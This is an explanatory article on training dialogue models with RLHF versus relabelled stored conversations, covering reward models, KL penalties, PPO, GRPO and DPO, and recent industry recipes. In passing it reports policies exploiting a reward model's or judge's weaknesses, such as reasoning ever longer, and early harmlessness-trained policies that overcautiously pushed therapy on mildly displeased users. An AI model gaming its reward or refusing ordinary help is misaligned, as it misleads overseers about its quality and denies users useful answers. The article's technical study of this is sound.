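# Training dialogue models with RLHF or with relabelled data: how the source of feedback changes the training signal

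## The two ways of training a dialogue model

A dialogue model is a language model that takes a conversation so far and produces the next reply. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. They then adjust the network so that it answers people usefully. This phase is called post-training. Much of it depends on feedback, a judgement of how good a reply is, which the training procedure uses to update the model.

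A dialogue model can be trained on feedback in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the dialogue model trains on replies it has just produced, which the second model scores. Relabelling starts with a fixed collection of past conversations, adds automatic reward estimates to them and trains the model on the result. Because RLHF also relies mostly on automatic scores, the two methods differ more in which replies are scored and whether people keep supplying new judgements than in whether the feedback is human or automatic.

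### How a language model becomes a policy

Before post-training, a network only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, answers in two sentences and stops.

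Formally the two are the same kind of object. Given a prompt x (in dialogue, the whole conversation so far), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a reply y of n tokens comes from choosing one token after another. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the tokens produced so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the finished reply as the trajectory. For most purposes, one can instead treat the entire reply as a single action. The policy is then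 the dialogue model, which gives each possible response a probability based on the conversation so far. Those probabilities add up to one, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely.

A reward is a number that measures how good an action was. In textbook RL, the environment supplies it. Lambert's simplest case is a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for the best reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, so training relies on human judgement instead. Lambert also lists other changes when RL is applied to language models. The policy starts from a capable pretrained network rather than from random behaviour, and one reward covers a whole response instead of each small step. In the standard setup, the prompts come from a dataset, so a reply doesn't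 affect the next prompt. This simplification doesn't suit conversation well, because the user's next message depends on the reply.

The aim of training is a high expected reward. For one prompt, this is the reward of each possible response weighted by its probability:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. Averaging over prompts gives the figure for the whole model. A training method can raise J only by shifting π towards responses with a high r, and to do so it needs some responses to look at and some value of r for each.

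### What imitation leaves undone

Both routes normally start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

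SFT involves no reward. It weights every example equally, whether excellent or merely acceptable, and no example shows the model what to avoid. Lambert points out that feedback on whole responses, by contrast, shows which of several responses is better and that some kinds of response are bad.

A subtler gap is that during SFT the model predicts each token from the words a human wrote before it, whereas in use it continues from its own words. If it starts badly, it has to continue a reply that no contractor would have begun, and its training included no examples of how to recover. Zhao and colleagues trace the problem back to older research on sequence learning and observe that it returns whenever a model is trained on text it did not generate. They also note that imitating external examples can introduce behaviour that the model would rarely produce by itself, which training on its own output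 tends not to do.

In the InstructGPT evaluations, people preferred the outputs of models trained on demonstrations to those of plain GPT-3. Further training on comparisons, which supply the feedback that demonstrations lack, led to another clear improvement in the ratings. The final 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. After ChatGPT appeared, many companies still doubted that they needed more than imitation. Lambert thinks they have been proved wrong, though he concedes that RLHF takes more data, computing and time.

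### The two routes

RLHF starts with the SFT model. People judge several of its responses to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained on these preference judgements to predict, as a score, how well people would judge any response. The policy then produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The updated policy produces the next batch of responses, and the loop repeats. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the loop for 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one response each) on about 31,000 prompts.

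Relabelling starts from conversations that already exist, such as customer-service logs or transcripts of an earlier bot. A person, or more often a program, attaches a reward to each response or to each whole conversation, and training then shifts the policy towards what scored well. The policy generates no new responses to be scored during training. This is a form of offline reinforcement learning (RL), which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as training on a fixed dataset that another policy, possibly an unknown one, collected once, with the new policy deployed only after training ends. An early example in dialogue is *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an MIT chatbot study that applied rewards to real human conversations after they had taken place. Relabelling is attractive because so much dialogue text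 already exists. However, as *CHAI* (2022) notes of its negotiation chatbot, offline RL still needs a reward for every conversation, and dialogue datasets with such annotations are many orders of magnitude smaller than those without, which is why estimated rewards are used.

### Who supplies the score, and who wrote the response

The two routes involve two separate choices. The score for a response can come directly from a person or from an estimate (a reward model, another language model or a formula). The response can be fresh, meaning the current policy produced it during training, or stored, meaning it was already in a fixed dataset, whoever wrote it. All four combinations of score source and response type occur.

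When a model is in use, its users' reactions can serve as scores for fresh responses. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its code-suggestion model on what users do with the suggestions. After each update, the old suggestions come from the previous policy, so the company has to release the new version and collect data from it before the next training step. Cursor said this takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It used a similar live method for its coding agent and reported that users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Chat services have comparable signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and mentions other signals, such as whether someone returns the next day.

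People can also score responses, which are then stored for training. For *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dozen evaluators held about 20,000 conversations with a bot and rated its utterances on a scale from −3 to 7. They also rated candidate utterances that the bot had not used. Researchers then trained new models on the ratings.

Relabelling usually means estimating a reward for each stored response. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) shows that this can take very little human labour. For each point in a stored conversation, the dataset holds the reply that actually followed and five replies from a model trained by imitation. An automatic measure then rewards each reply according to how close it is in meaning to the actual one.

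| | Fresh responses | Stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Score from a person** | Users react to the newest version of a deployed model (Cursor) | Evaluators rate a bot's utterances, and training on the ratings comes later (*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*) |
| **Score from an estimate** | A reward model scores what the policy has just produced: the main loop of RLHF (Ouyang and colleagues) | A program scores existing conversations: relabelling (*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*) |

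Despite its name, ordinary RLHF belongs in the bottom row. People label a sample of responses, and the reward model scores the rest. None of the 256,000 episodes in InstructGPT's RL loop had a human label. The human labels can also be fairly old by the time they are used to train the policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model, but in practice most of their comparisons covered responses from the SFT models, and only some covered responses from models already trained with RL.

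A team that moves from RLHF to relabelling but keeps the same reward model changes which responses the reward model scores. It doesn't replace people with a machine, because the reward model already does the scoring in RLHF. Whether people continue labelling is a separate decision with either method. A team can run RLHF for months on one ageing set of comparisons, or pay raters to relabel stored transcripts every week.

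The table's columns correspond roughly to the standard distinction between on-policy learning, which uses the current policy's own responses, and off-policy learning, which uses responses from some other policy. Writers often treat these terms as synonyms for online and offline, but Zhao and colleagues use online and offline to describe whether new data keep arriving during training, regardless of which policy produced them. Levine and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which each successive policy adds its experience to a growing pool and training draws on the whole pool. This training is online but mostly off-policy, because new data keep arriving while most of the pool comes from earlier policies.

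Training data can also be on-policy to different degrees. InstructGPT's training sampled 512 responses at a time, split them into eight portions and updated the policy after each, so the last portion came from a policy seven updates old. A transcript from a different company's bot is much further from the current policy. In a popular compromise between the two, the model generates its own dataset at the start, a reward model scores it once, and the responses and scores then stay fixed. Such data are on-policy at the first update and slightly less so at each later one.

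Training on a fixed dataset and training on fresh responses can give different results even when the same reward model scores both, and neither is inherently better. *CroCo* (2026) compared the two using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model in the training loop. The same external reward model ranked the responses in both versions. With a fixed dataset, the gain over the baseline reached about 0.6 by step 200 and held. With fresh responses and live scores, the result stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The proposed explanation is that live training amplifies the reward model's biases. This is one comparison with one reward model, and it conflicts with much other work. For instance, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that each round of fresh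 responses makes the next round more informative.

### Several things called relabelling

In its plainest sense, relabelling means attaching reward estimates to stored conversations after the fact, or replacing old labels with new ones, and then training on the result. But it is not one settled method, and researchers use the word for procedures that alter quite different parts of the data:

- Scoring old transcripts: the text stays as it was, and each response or conversation receives a reward.
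- Conditioning on a score: the score becomes part of the prompt, so that the model learns to produce responses of a requested quality.
- Re-pairing: a stored preference pair yields new pairs, in some of which the other response wins.
- Rewriting a turn: a better turn replaces a weak one, a model generates the rest of the conversation, and the new version receives its own reward.
- Changing the task: the conversation stays and its goal changes, so that a failure at one task counts as a success at another.

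*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines conditioning and re-pairing. Suppose a judge model gave two responses 9 and 8 out of 10. Ordinary preference training steers the model away from the second response, although it is nearly as good as the first. The paper's method instead adds a target score g to the prompt and defines a new reward, −(g − r)², which is highest when a response's score r equals g. With a target of 9, the first response gets 0 and the second −1, so the first is still preferred, but a target of 8 reverses the order. Each original pair therefore yields two training pairs. When the model is used, the prompt always sets the target to 10.

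Rewriting produces conversations that never took place. Everything after the altered turn is simulated, including the human partner's replies, so the quality of the data is limited by the quality of the simulator. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), a language model also assigns the reward, given a description of the task and a few scored dialogues as examples.

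One way to relabel a dialogue is to change its task and keep its words. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) replaces the context that defined the task with one in which the dialogue would have succeeded, so failed dialogues can still be used for training. *AgentHER* (2026) uses a similar method for AI agents. One model writes a new user request that the recorded actions satisfy, and a second model checks that they match.

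### A small example

In a simple example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and a reward model estimates their rewards at 2, 1 and 0. A team wants to improve its current model and also has ten stored responses to the same prompt from an older bot.

| Response | Estimated reward | Probability under the current model | Copies in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
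| B | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |

The current model's expected reward is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.8. It rarely gives the response with the highest estimated reward, and the older bot's ten responses do not include it.

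## Training with human comparisons and fresh responses

In the three-response example, the current model gives response A one time in ten. If it answers the prompt 16 times, A appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. When A appears, the reward model scores it above the others, and the update makes it more common, so nobody has to write A or find it in an archive. The scores of 2, 1 and 0 are based on human judgement, so RLHF begins with people comparing pairs of responses.

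### Collecting the comparisons

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is a detailed early account of this method for open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model about any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The workers wrote the prompts as well as judging the responses, and each choice influenced the next prompt. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

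Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Early on, the researchers noticed that roughly 20 workers were producing about 80% of it, so they vetted those workers, mainly by reading their dialogues. They hoped that people who write well and raise interesting topics would also judge well. They did not screen anyone for agreement with their own choices, and they left "helpful" almost undefined, apart from telling workers that lying isn't helpful. When they later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs, they agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers called this agreement poor compared with similar projects.

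The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The team threw out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, so training treated a somewhat better response the same as a far better one. InstructGPT's contractors instead ranked whole groups of responses, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs from a single reading of the prompt. Google's dialogue model LaMDA used absolute ratings rather than comparisons.

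For harmlessness, Anthropic instead had workers try to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two replies, so these conversations got worse as they went on. This helped find bad behaviour, but it left almost no examples of good answers late in a hostile conversation, and a flat refusal already scored near the top of what the data contained. Earlier in the project, many of the resulting policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the RL stage, and advised others to let workers steer towards the better response.

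It also matters which model writes the responses that people compare. Anthropic used three sources during the project. The first was its starting model, which it had trained to behave as if a set of example dialogues preceded every conversation. The second was the same model with rejection sampling. The model wrote several responses, usually 16, and the worker saw only the one that an early reward model scored highest. The third was a series of models trained with RLHF.

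| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Starting model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, renewed about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The last column falls because the responses improve. Telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than telling two good answers apart.

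More recent collections rely more on specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open set of 40,476 comparisons, and specialists judged the science, coding and multilingual parts, which make up 54% of it. Agreement between its raters reaches 0.89 on a weighted kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 63%, because the weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. Still, it suggests that low agreement in preference data is avoidable.

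### Fitting the reward model

A reward model has to turn many choices between two responses into one number per response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability that people prefer response A to response B to depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices favour the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. In the running example, where A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, people would therefore choose A over B, or B over C, about 73% of the time, and A over C about 88% of the time.

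The Bradley-Terry formula can be read as a model of how people choose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces this reading to older research on choices between options such as ways of travelling through a city. In this model, a person perceives each response's true score plus some random error, and picks whichever response seems to score higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the probability of each choice is exactly the one given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

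To fit the model, the training procedure takes each recorded choice and lowers the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The push has size 1 − σ(gap). If the model already puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the push is only 0.12. If it had the rejected response 1 point ahead, the push is 0.73, so surprising choices move the scores most. Disagreement between raters has a meaning here as well. When 73 people in 100 choose A, the upward and downward pushes balance at a gap of about 1. In practice a pair often has only one judgement, and the model has to infer such proportions from similar pairs.

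The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues note that preference data alone therefore cannot single out one reward function. This does not harm the policy update described below, because a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out. Assuming that quality lies on a single scale is more of a simplification. Bai and colleagues caution that if A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, people may not prefer A to C as strongly as a 4-point gap implies.

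Anthropic's reward models, which the company calls preference models, were language models that output a score at the end of each response. They ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, while InstructGPT's had at most 6 billion. The accuracy of Anthropic's models rose fairly steadily with both model size and the amount of data. The models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. When they predicted that people would prefer a response 73% of the time, people chose it at close to that rate. The largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because a model fitted to tens of thousands of inconsistent choices can average out some of the individual errors.

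The reward model's accuracy dropped, however, when both responses in a pair scored highly. RL moves the policy towards such responses, so the reward model is least reliable on the responses the trained policy produces.

### Updating the policy

Once there is a reward model, the loop can run without people. Suppose the policy answers the example prompt four times and produces A, B, B and C, which the reward model scores 2, 1, 1 and 0. The simplest update algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score. This works on average, but in any one batch it raises the probability of every response with a positive score, including mediocre ones that happened to come up often.

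Subtracting a baseline removes much of that noise. One convenient baseline for a response is the average score of the other responses in its group. For A, the others average 0.67, so A's advantage (its score minus the baseline) is 1.33. For each B, the others average 1, so its advantage is 0. For C, they average 1.33, so its advantage is −1.33. The update now raises A's probability, lowers C's and doesn't push B's either way. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response makes the update steadier without changing its average direction.

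The update changes the network's weights, so making the tokens of A more probable also changes how the model answers similar prompts. This is why training on tens of thousands of prompts can alter the model's behaviour in general.

If nothing held the policy back, it would go on moving towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The KL penalty is the standard restraint. For each sampled response, the procedure subtracts from the score

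β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become three times as probable as it was pays 1.1β. One that has become rarer gets a bonus.

### What the penalised objective aims at

Averaged over responses, the penalty becomes the KL divergence, so the whole procedure tries to maximise

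E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive from the same theory of choice:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is optimal.

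In the example with β = 1, A's weight is 0.1 × e² = 0.739, B's is 0.6 × e = 1.631 and C's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.670, gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.61 and 0.11. The expected reward rises from 0.80 to about 1.16. The KL divergence is 0.18, so the penalised objective is 0.98.

B scored above the old average, yet its probability has hardly changed. The penalised scores explain why. At the new probabilities, A's penalised score is 2 − 1.02 = 0.98 and B's is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. C is now rarer than before, so its penalty is negative and its penalised score is 0 + 0.98 = 0.98. Because all three are equal, every advantage is zero and the update no longer changes the probabilities. Training settles where the differences in reward between responses equal the differences in their penalties.

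A different β moves that resting point:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward gain ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 0.82 |

Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

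For a real model, nobody can compute the optimum directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ different ten-token replies. Training instead uses sampling and small updates to move towards the optimum.

In all their RLHF runs, Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy over much of training. They explain that a small step away from the starting policy changes the expected reward in proportion to the size of the step, because nobody had tuned that policy for this reward. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the start, so it grows with the square of the step. Reward therefore grows with √KL while the step is small. The three-response example shows the same pattern in the last column of the table, where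 the ratio is nearly constant and falls only once A dominates.

If this relation holds, a team can estimate how far a policy must move to reach a given score. Bai and colleagues speculate that while the relation is linear, RLHF may be concentrating the model on behaviour it already had, and that new skills would show up as a departure from the line. The relation applies to the reward model's score, not to people's opinion of the result.

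Their runs also show that a trained policy can be far from the optimum given by the formula. They set the penalty coefficient to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. They thought it might be unnecessary. With a coefficient that small, the exact optimum would put almost all the probability on the top-scoring response. Their policies stayed well short of that because training was gradual and stopped early enough, and the penalty had little effect.

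### PPO and the simpler policy-gradient methods

InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistants were both trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that predates language-model assistants. PPO extends the update above by assigning credit token by token and limiting how much the policy can change in response to a single batch. One round goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the system stores the probability it gave to each token.
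2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the system subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A further network, the critic, estimates at each token how much reward the response will eventually earn from there. The difference between how things turned out and what the critic expected becomes that token's advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its stored one.
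5. Once that ratio leaves a set band, the objective stops rewarding further movement in the same direction. With a band of 20%, a good token that began at a probability of 0.50 earns nothing more beyond 0.60, and a bad one earns nothing more below 0.40.
6. The critic trains on the same batch. After a few passes the system discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

The band in the fifth step, called clipping, lets the system train on each batch more than once without the policy moving too far from the one that generated the data. In its final runs, Anthropic trained on each sample four times.

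PPO's conservative updates made sense in settings such as robotics and games, where reward estimates vary widely between attempts. Zeng and colleagues report the argument that fine-tuning a language model involves much less of this noise, so much of the algorithm is unnecessary. PPO's critic also takes up memory, in addition to that used by the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops the critic and uses the baseline from the worked example, the mean score of the other responses in the group. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) names it as the main RLHF algorithm for both the on-device and the server models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which in the example gives A an advantage of 1.41 and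 C −1.41. Because of this division, scores of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 would produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO amplifies small and possibly meaningless differences when all the responses are nearly equally good.

All these algorithms use fresh responses, each with a score. Switching between them changes the resources needed for training and its stability, but not the source of the feedback.

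### Online DPO

Direct preference optimisation removes the reward model from the policy update by running the closed-form solution backwards. If the best policy multiplies old probabilities by exp(reward/β), one can read the difference in reward between two responses off the change in their probabilities, and Z(x) cancels. In the example, A's probability has grown by a factor of 2.77 and B's by 1.02. The logarithms of those factors differ by 1, which is the gap between their rewards. The policy can therefore serve as its own reward model in the Bradley-Terry loss:

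−log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs. In the online version, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a step on the loss above before generating the next pair. Online DPO needs no critic or advantage estimate, but unlike the original, it needs a judge during training. The judge is usually a reward model. In a variant called OAIF, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, it is another language model.

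Mistral AI tried both versions on *Voxtral* (2025), a model that takes speech as input. The policy wrote two responses to each conversation, and a text-only reward model ranked them using a transcript in place of the audio. Both versions improved the responses, and the online version was more effective. *CroCo* found the opposite, so fresh pairs don't always work better.

### One batch of comparisons or a running supply

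People use "online" to mean either fresh responses or fresh judgements. Standard RLHF has only fresh responses, and *D2PO* (2024) points out that the same is true of most versions of online DPO.

A team can collect one batch of comparisons before training, fit a reward model to it, and train against that model until progress stops. This lets the team plan the labelling and repeat the RL stage as often as it likes. But as training continues, the policy moves away from the responses people judged, and the reward model eventually has to extrapolate. Live collection keeps the feedback matched to the policy by gathering reactions to its current responses, as Cursor does with its users. That requires a deployed system or a standing pool of raters, and each update has to wait for new feedback.

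Anthropic's project used an intermediate approach, which Bai and colleagues call iterated online RLHF. Roughly once a week, the team put its best policy into the chat interface, collected new comparisons of its responses and mixed them with the old ones. It then trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch on the enlarged set, instead of updating the previous week's models. The aim was to collect more comparisons of high-quality responses, which were scarce in the data for the first reward models.

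RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, so workers might keep seeing the same few kinds of answer from a newly trained policy. The team therefore put several snapshots into the interface at once, from different points in training and from different rounds. Workers' choices between snapshots also showed which were better.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the renewed process to those trained on the earlier data. They also preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against reading much into that figure. Because the later model in the first comparison also had about 20% more data and better training settings, the researchers ran a controlled experiment to test the effect of renewal on helpfulness alone. They trained two policies with the same settings, each against a reward model fitted to 44,000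 comparisons. One reward model used only comparisons of the starting model's responses, while the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Workers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This is good evidence that the choice of responses to compare matters, even when the number of comparisons stays fixed. It is weaker evidence that weekly renewal helps. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which a team can do once and without RL, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the online data. The researchers also suspect that the workers improved as the project went on, in which case the later comparisons may be better for that reason.

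### Human comparisons beside AI judges and rubrics

In 2022, RLHF made up most of an assistant's training after imitation learning. Lambert now describes it as one part of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Tests can grade code and an answer key can grade arithmetic, so neither needs a rater. For qualities that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, uses to grade a response. Some developers use rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and others use human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics.

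NVIDIA's Nemotron models are an unusually well-documented example of how human comparisons are now used in this setting. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses them to train a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring each from 1 to 5 and ranking the pair on a six-point scale. The training data were the human judgements in the HelpSteer3 collection, along with part of a public set of votes from a chatbot-comparison site and some synthetic safety data. The reward model was itself trained with RL, with a penalty for every point by which its scores differed from the human ones.

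The judge then scored the policy's responses, 16 for each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so the developers arranged the responses in a circle and compared each only with its two neighbours, which took 16. A response's reward was its average score over its two comparisons. The policy soon began to reason longer and longer before answering, although the judge was given only the final answers. The developers added a bonus for brevity relative to the rest of the group, which cut verbosity by 30% with no loss of accuracy. This stage came between two rounds of RLVR.

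One set of human judgements can help train several models in this way. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same preference data and base model for its judge. It mainly changed the number of comparisons, by having the judge compare every pair of responses to a prompt.

As policies grew stronger, they exploited more of the judge's weaknesses. In response, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a larger judge, built from the Ultra model itself and trained to follow written principles when a developer supplies them. The developers ran RLHF several times, testing the policy for weaknesses after each run and assembling data to target them. This loop resembles Anthropic's weekly one, except that people can redirect the judge by changing its principles, without training a new reward model or waiting for a new batch of votes.

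In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still used newly collected preference data. For the Super model, it used RLHF as the main method for training an "alignment teacher", a specialist in chat. A judge compared each of the teacher's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4, and the reward was the average of the marks on separate rubrics. The final model then learned from this teacher and from others that specialise in reasoning, agentic tasks and vision. It wrote its own responses, and the relevant teacher corrected them token by token. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. These shares roughly indicate that preference training makes up a substantial minority of the last phase of a current recipe, where human preferences reach the policy through a judge model and rubrics.

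Other developers collect no new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) still uses the name RLHF for a stage in which an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the policy's fresh responses. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic released from its 2022 project, but the RL training doesn't use the crowdworkers' choices. Any human judgement in that stage comes from the data that other people used to train the reward model.

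## Scoring a stored set of conversations

In the three-response example, the older bot produced ten responses, four copies of B and six of C. A scorer that gives B a 1 and C a 0 steers the policy towards B, and a different scorer could steer it towards C, but no scorer can add A to the data. Relabelling doesn't change the responses, so most of the work goes into the labels. A team has to clean the transcripts, choose a scorer, decide how much text each score covers, make scores comparable across conversations, and check the result against human judgement.

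### Choosing and cleaning the transcripts

Raw logs contain little feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chats that users shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. In a sample of 10,000 messages that users sent after a response, about 82% expressed no view of the response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests. After filtering WildChat, the researchers kept about 186,000 responses whose follow-up gave some evidence of quality.

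Some of that evidence is misleading. When a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains, which makes the refusal look like a bad response. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. With this correction, their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with only 28.5% without it. However, on harmless prompts, where the helpful response is the right choice, the correction lowered accuracy from 97% to 72%.

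Different logs need different filters. In a coding assistant's logs, for example, the scorer has to separate pasted error messages from what the user wrote, because the messages look like anger. Some complaints reflect only one user's preferences, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model pick out the criticism that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% of the cases qualified.

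### Choosing a scorer

| Scorer | Stored responses it can score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit votes | Very few | Most users never vote |
| Cues in the user's text | Those that drew a telling reply | Satisfied users often say nothing |
| Reward model | All | Less reliable on responses unlike its training data |
| AI judge | All | Overlooks some errors that users notice |
| Labels from preference pairs | Those that people have compared | Ignores the size of the difference |

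Explicit votes are the most direct evidence but also the scarcest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Meta assembled a million responses, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict which responses would get one. It treated every response without a heart as a negative example, although a missing heart is weak evidence of poor quality. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The classifier is therefore a good predictor of hearts, but users mostly give hearts to messages with a positive tone.

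Users' next messages provide feedback more often than explicit votes do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers had voted on 0.6% of turns, while automatic sentiment analysis found a positive or negative signal in about 8%. Negative signals outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Praise is also rare in general chat, at 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which explains that people often leave once they are satisfied. A scorer that relies on these cues therefore detects many more failures than successes.

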